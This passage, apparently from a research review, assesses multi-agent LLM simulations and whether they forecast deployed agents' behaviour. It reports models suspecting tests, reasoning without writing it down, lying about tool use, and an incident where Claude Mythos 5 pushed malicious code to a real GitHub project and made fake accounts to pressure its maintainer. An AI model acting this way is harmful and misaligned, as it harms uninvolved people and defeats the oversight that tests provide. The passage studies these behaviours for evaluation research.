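The second control overturned Bin Tareaf's first explanation of how conventions form. SILICA records a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match, so it cannot record one before the 50th interaction. Six models reached a convention at exactly that point. In the five whose detailed records survived, agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf took this to mean that the agents were retrieving a convention without negotiating.

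Every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Agents might therefore have agreed only because they all picked the top item. After reading the transcripts, Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name.

The five models still formed conventions, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions. They settled on the same names as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as its position. Qwen2.5-7B took 14 to 24 times as long as before and converged in only two of three runs. R1-Distill was as fast as before but settled on E instead of A. Even the slowest model needed only about half as many interactions as a classical simulation of the naming game with simple programmed agents, which needs a median of 2,076.

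Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided both problems from the start. They shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction. They left A out of their ten letters because, when given the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose it. SILICA's list included A, which may account for some of the instant agreement.

Bin Tareaf interprets the slower convergence as genuine negotiation. That is plausible, but agents with a strong shared preference could reach a high match rate without influencing one another much. A more direct test would keep every agent's memory empty throughout. If the agents still agreed on a name, the agreement could not have come from a convention passed between them.

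### Three grades of claim

SILICA grades claims in three tiers:

- **Tier 1, exploratory.** The result holds in at least one model under the standard conditions.
- **Tier 2, robust.** The direction of the result also survives at least 80% of the changes to the set-up, in at least three model families, and does not reverse under the altered payoffs.
- **Tier 3, transferable.** The result also matches the human figure, and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism found in people.

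No result reached Tier 3. Convention formation reached Tier 2 and everything else stayed at Tier 1.

The one Tier 2 grade is doubtful. It rests on three model families, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, but the first two come from the same developer. Counting developers instead of families would reduce the count to two and the claim to Tier 1. The payoff rule is also a poor fit for this game, because the altered version rewards agents for choosing different names. Agents that responded to the new incentive would stop forming conventions and fail the test, while agents that ignored it would pass.

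Bin Tareaf worked alone, and nobody else checked the analysis code against the data. Bin Tareaf posted the plan online about three hours before the first run, with the equivalence margins and main outcomes fixed. The plan did not include the three tiers, so the results may have influenced where the boundaries between them were set. The low grades are still believable because they follow from large mismatches with human behaviour. But they apply to small open models, and the strongest current models might score differently.

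### Simulated people and actual AI agents

For research on people, these results justify using such agents to suggest hypotheses, but not to predict how a group will develop or how a new rule will affect it. A perfect match with a famous experiment would be weak evidence, because the model's training data may include the results. Matching an unpublished experiment would be much more convincing.

Another option is to use a model that can't have read the relevant research. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1930. If Talkie agents reproduced the results of later experiments, they could not be recalling them, but a failure to reproduce them might be because Talkie is a weaker model.

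Tier 3 is largely irrelevant to research on AI agents, which need not resemble people. Repeating a known experiment is also real behaviour. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, SILICA made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, when players of the ordinary game often defect. Defecting lost it points, whether or not it was repeating a pattern it remembered.

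If agents are reciting a known experiment, their behavior may not carry over to other settings. The final-round defections may depend on cues from the familiar game, such as numbered rounds and a payoff table, and might disappear in a business negotiation that has neither. Claims that defection occurs in the tested game, and how often, still hold, but a claim that it generalizes needs tests in settings the model is unlikely to associate with the experiment.

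*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of machine groups from its rules. The exemption makes sense for a study that only describes what the agents did. It is too lenient for a study that concludes interaction caused the behaviour, because agents with the same memories could behave alike without interacting.

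## From the simulator to deployed agents

A simulator can misrepresent at least six things that a deployment claim depends on:

| Feature | How a simulator can get it wrong | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Tool replies are invented, never fail or contradict one another | Ask a judge to tell simulated replies from logged ones |
| Stakes | Nobody loses money or gets hurt | Vary the evidence that the consequences are real and see whether behaviour changes |
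| Incentives | The prompt states payoffs or needs that no employer would set | Use the deployed agent's actual instructions and a sample of its real tasks |
| Length of operation | Runs end before memory fills up or small errors accumulate | Plot the outcome against time and take some runs to full length |
| Other agents | Every agent is a copy of one model | Record which agents meet in the field and vary the mixture |
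| People | Nobody complains, refuses or switches the agent off, or a model plays the people | Compare the simulated people's replies with logged replies from real ones |

The choice of tasks alone can reverse a comparison between two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models in simulated hacking exercises that began after several failed attempts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in these exercises Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. Both results can be right, so a company should give more weight to OpenAI's if it wants an agent for ordinary programming and to AISI's if it wants one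 for security work.

The hacking exercises also show how the length of a run can distort a rate. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a third party in 8% of runs, but in 153 of the 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it can process before the planned end. It might have attacked more often if those runs had continued.

Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because a command's result depends on files, accounts and services outside the conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to write the replies tools would have given in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A language-model judge then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. With a basic simulator, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the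 simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. A different judge might still notice clues that this one missed.

### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can bias the results in either direction. It may conclude that nobody can get hurt and do things it would not do when deployed, so the simulation overstates the danger. The simulation understates the danger if the agent behaves better than it would when deployed because it thinks someone is testing its conduct. An agent can recognise a test it has never read about, so this problem can arise even when the agent is not repeating a memorised experiment.

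In 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The table compares this with rates from Järviniemi and colleagues and from Williams and colleagues. An alignment test here measures whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is.

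| Model and setting | What its written reasoning contained | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, one AISI test | Considered whether this was an evaluation | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI's hacking exercises | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same exercises | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5, the same exercises | Considered that this might be an alignment test | 2% |
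| GPT-5.2, two groups of alignment tests | Reasoned that this was an alignment test | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2, real ChatGPT conversations | Reasoned that this was an alignment test | 0.018% |
| OpenAI's internal agents, real work | Suspected a simulation | 0.76% |

Most of these rates are not comparable, because some count a model considering that it might be in a test and others count it stating this as fact. The two GPT-5.2 rows use the same measure, and the model raised the possibility at least 67 times as often in alignment tests as in real conversations. Newer models may suspect tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

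A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the hacking exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in its reasoning during the task. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but models can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recognising that a simulated town is fictional probably takes less reasoning than solving those problems.

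The clues that reveal a test are often crude. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.38% of real conversations, mostly because of exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A ten-round game with a payoff table is probably just as easy to recognize as a test. When they built their simulation from real users' conversations instead, all three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

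### Changing what the agent believes

A model may often suspect that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several such experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem raised and lowered test awareness by altering models' internal activity as the models ran. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed.

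AISI ran the most detailed experiment after a real incident. In July 2026, its staff were testing models on simulated corporate networks, and Claude Mythos 5 could not break into its assigned target. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as a simulated character. The attack failed, but it supports Soto's warning about giving agents internet access.

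Järviniemi and colleagues then tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated:

1. They took the summary of past work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and removed misleading words such as "persona".
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet.
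3. They restarted the task from the edited summary, with a language model supplying the tool replies, and recorded whether the attack went on. They did this 25 times for each of nine numbers of added statements.
4. In separate copies, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but it kept attacking at the same rate. With 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

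The belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore probably didn't cause the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. If this explanation is right, making the simulation more convincing would hardly change how often Mythos 5 attacks. But the evidence comes from one incident, and Mythos 5 might respond differently in others.

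Suspicion of an alignment test may matter more for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reconstruction, and its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Claude models also did better in AISI's wider set of hacking exercises, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Repeating the edits with statements that make an alignment test seem more or less likely would help separate the two.

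There is good reason to keep runs in which the agent says it is in a simulation, because agents sometimes say this when it is false. The agent in the GitHub attack did, and so did agents in 0.76% of OpenAI's real internal traffic, about one case in 130.

### Comparing simulated and real behaviour

The incident also allows a comparison between a simulation and real events, though not a very fair one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic later restarted the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the restarted runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

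The 83% applies only once a run has reached that point. If 5% of new runs got that far, about 4% would end in an attack. AISI's 60% comes from 100 scenarios designed to resemble the incident, all starting after failed attempts. The original runs instead started afresh, and the count of 10 covers any unsanctioned action by any of seven models. The simulations therefore show that the behaviour recurs under similar conditions and is not unique to one model. They didn't predict how often it would happen, since researchers built them afterwards. The "real" setting was also a test, with safeguards switched off.

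Williams and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their study of ChatGPT. They wanted to know before a release how often a new model would misbehave, for example by lying about its use of tools. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model.

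For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before and cover nine of the 20 kinds. The simulation came closer to the real rate for six of the nine, but its overall advantage was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.047). The other forecast assumed that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation beat it for 11 of the 20 kinds but was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66).

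The simulation was most useful when real rates changed. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Over three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a no-change forecast would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model.

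The worst error was in "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

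forecast / real = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / real)

The first factor measures how much users' conversations changed between the two models, and the second measures how far the simulator departs from the real service when the model and the conversations are the same. The largest errors came mainly from the simulator, and without its contribution the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The same check would work for a simulated market or town. Researchers could take agents that are already deployed, run them in the simulator, and see whether it reproduces their logs from deployment.

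This is much better evidence about deployment than a simulation alone, but it concerns one model replying once to one user. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early trials that simulated several turns. That may not hold for groups of agents, where a single defection can change the rest of the interaction. The sample of real conversations also excluded business customers, programming agents and anything with an attached file. Because the same grader scored the forecast and the outcome, any kind of lie it always misses would be missing from both.

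Field data have other faults. Companies change instructions and safeguards while a model is in use. In the ChatGPT data, the median variation in misbehaviour while one model was deployed was larger than the median change from one model to the next. On an open network such as Moltbook, a reader usually can't tell from a post whether the agent's owner dictated it. There is often no control group, so if deployed shopping agents favour fast sellers, those sellers may just be better. Flaws in the field data can therefore cause a mismatch between simulation and field data.

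### Whether longer and more open worlds are closer to deployment

Emergence AI, the company behind the five simulated towns, argues that most tests of agents resemble exams, which set a bounded task and end within hours. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* also reports this comparison. Akkil and colleagues point out that deployed agents may run for weeks, build up memories and deal with agents from other companies. Small biases can compound over that time, and a test of one agent can't show what it picks up from others. To bring the towns closer to real work, the researchers gave the agents live news, weather and internet access.

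They are right that short tests of single agents can't measure these things. But of the six features in the table at the start of this section, their design mainly improves length and the mix of agents. Its incentives are further from deployment than those of many short tests. Agents in the town die unless their colleagues vote to pay them, and they have a tool for punching. Few companies run agents under either condition. The town also has no employer who monitors and corrects the agents. A two-hour test with a company's real instructions and tools could easily predict more about that company's agents than two weeks in the town.

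Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that opening the simulation to live outside information makes it harder to attribute long-run behaviour to any one cause, and they let researchers switch it off. When it is on, runs in different weeks take place under different conditions.

They also suggest that operators could forecast how a group will end up from its first days, because the towns had visibly diverged within a week. This is the most useful idea in their argument, since it would let operators intervene in time. But two of the five towns had already died out by then, so there was nothing left to forecast for those two. A proper test would record a forecast on day three for towns whose outcome was still undecided, and compare it with a simple rule such as projecting the energy agents have left.

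### A forecast recorded before deployment

The most direct test of a simulator is to record its predictions about a deployment before the deployment begins. OpenAI's study came close. The researchers fixed their predictions, which OpenAI describes as pre-registered, before looking at the real outcomes, but the predictions incorporated a change made to the simulator after GPT-5.4's release. Publishing a timestamped forecast before launch would rule out any influence from the results. OpenAI has since moved towards this. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, has separate sections of forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use.

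The market that Bansal and colleagues simulated would make a good test for groups of agents, because its main result, the bias towards the first offer, is easy to measure elsewhere. A company about to open a real market to such agents could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the outcome.** Choose a measure that works in both places, such as how much more often agents accept an offer when it arrives first.
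2. **Run the simulator with the agents that will go live.** Use their actual instructions and tools, and the expected mixture of models.
3. **Publish the forecast before launch.** Give an interval as well as a single figure, and fix the code that will do the scoring. The interval has to allow for differences between the simulator and the market, not only for variation between runs.
4. **Add simple rival forecasts.** One could be that order has no effect, and another that the effect equals that of the agents' previous version.
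5. **Randomise in the field.** For a random share of purchases, the market delivers comparable offers in random order. This provides the missing control group, because fast sellers can no longer win by being better.
6. **Log what people do.** Record when a customer overrules an agent or an employee changes its instructions, and analyse those purchases separately.
7. **Score every forecast and publish the misses.**

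If the agents favour the first offer about as much as the simulator predicted, and the rival forecasts are less accurate, the company has good reason to trust the simulator on this question. If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the company can run the live agents' purchases through the simulator, as Williams and colleagues did, to find out whether the error came from the simulator or from the expected conditions.

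Correct forecasts for one launch would still be limited evidence that the simulator predicts deployments in general. They all share the same simulator, models and market, so they can all be right or wrong together, and the general claim needs several launches. Each launch also changes the market. Sellers who learn that answering quickly gives them an advantage will answer faster, and the advantage may eventually disappear, so a forecast has to state the period it covers.

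Forecasts of harm are also hard to check. If a simulation predicts that agents will fix prices, a responsible company will change the agents before launch, and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. The company can instead forecast the behaviour of the corrected agents. It can also test the simulator on harmless behaviour, such as how long agents negotiate, although success there is weaker evidence that the simulator can predict price fixing. Forecasts of rare harms are even harder to check. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and a real deployment might take months to show whether the forecast was right.
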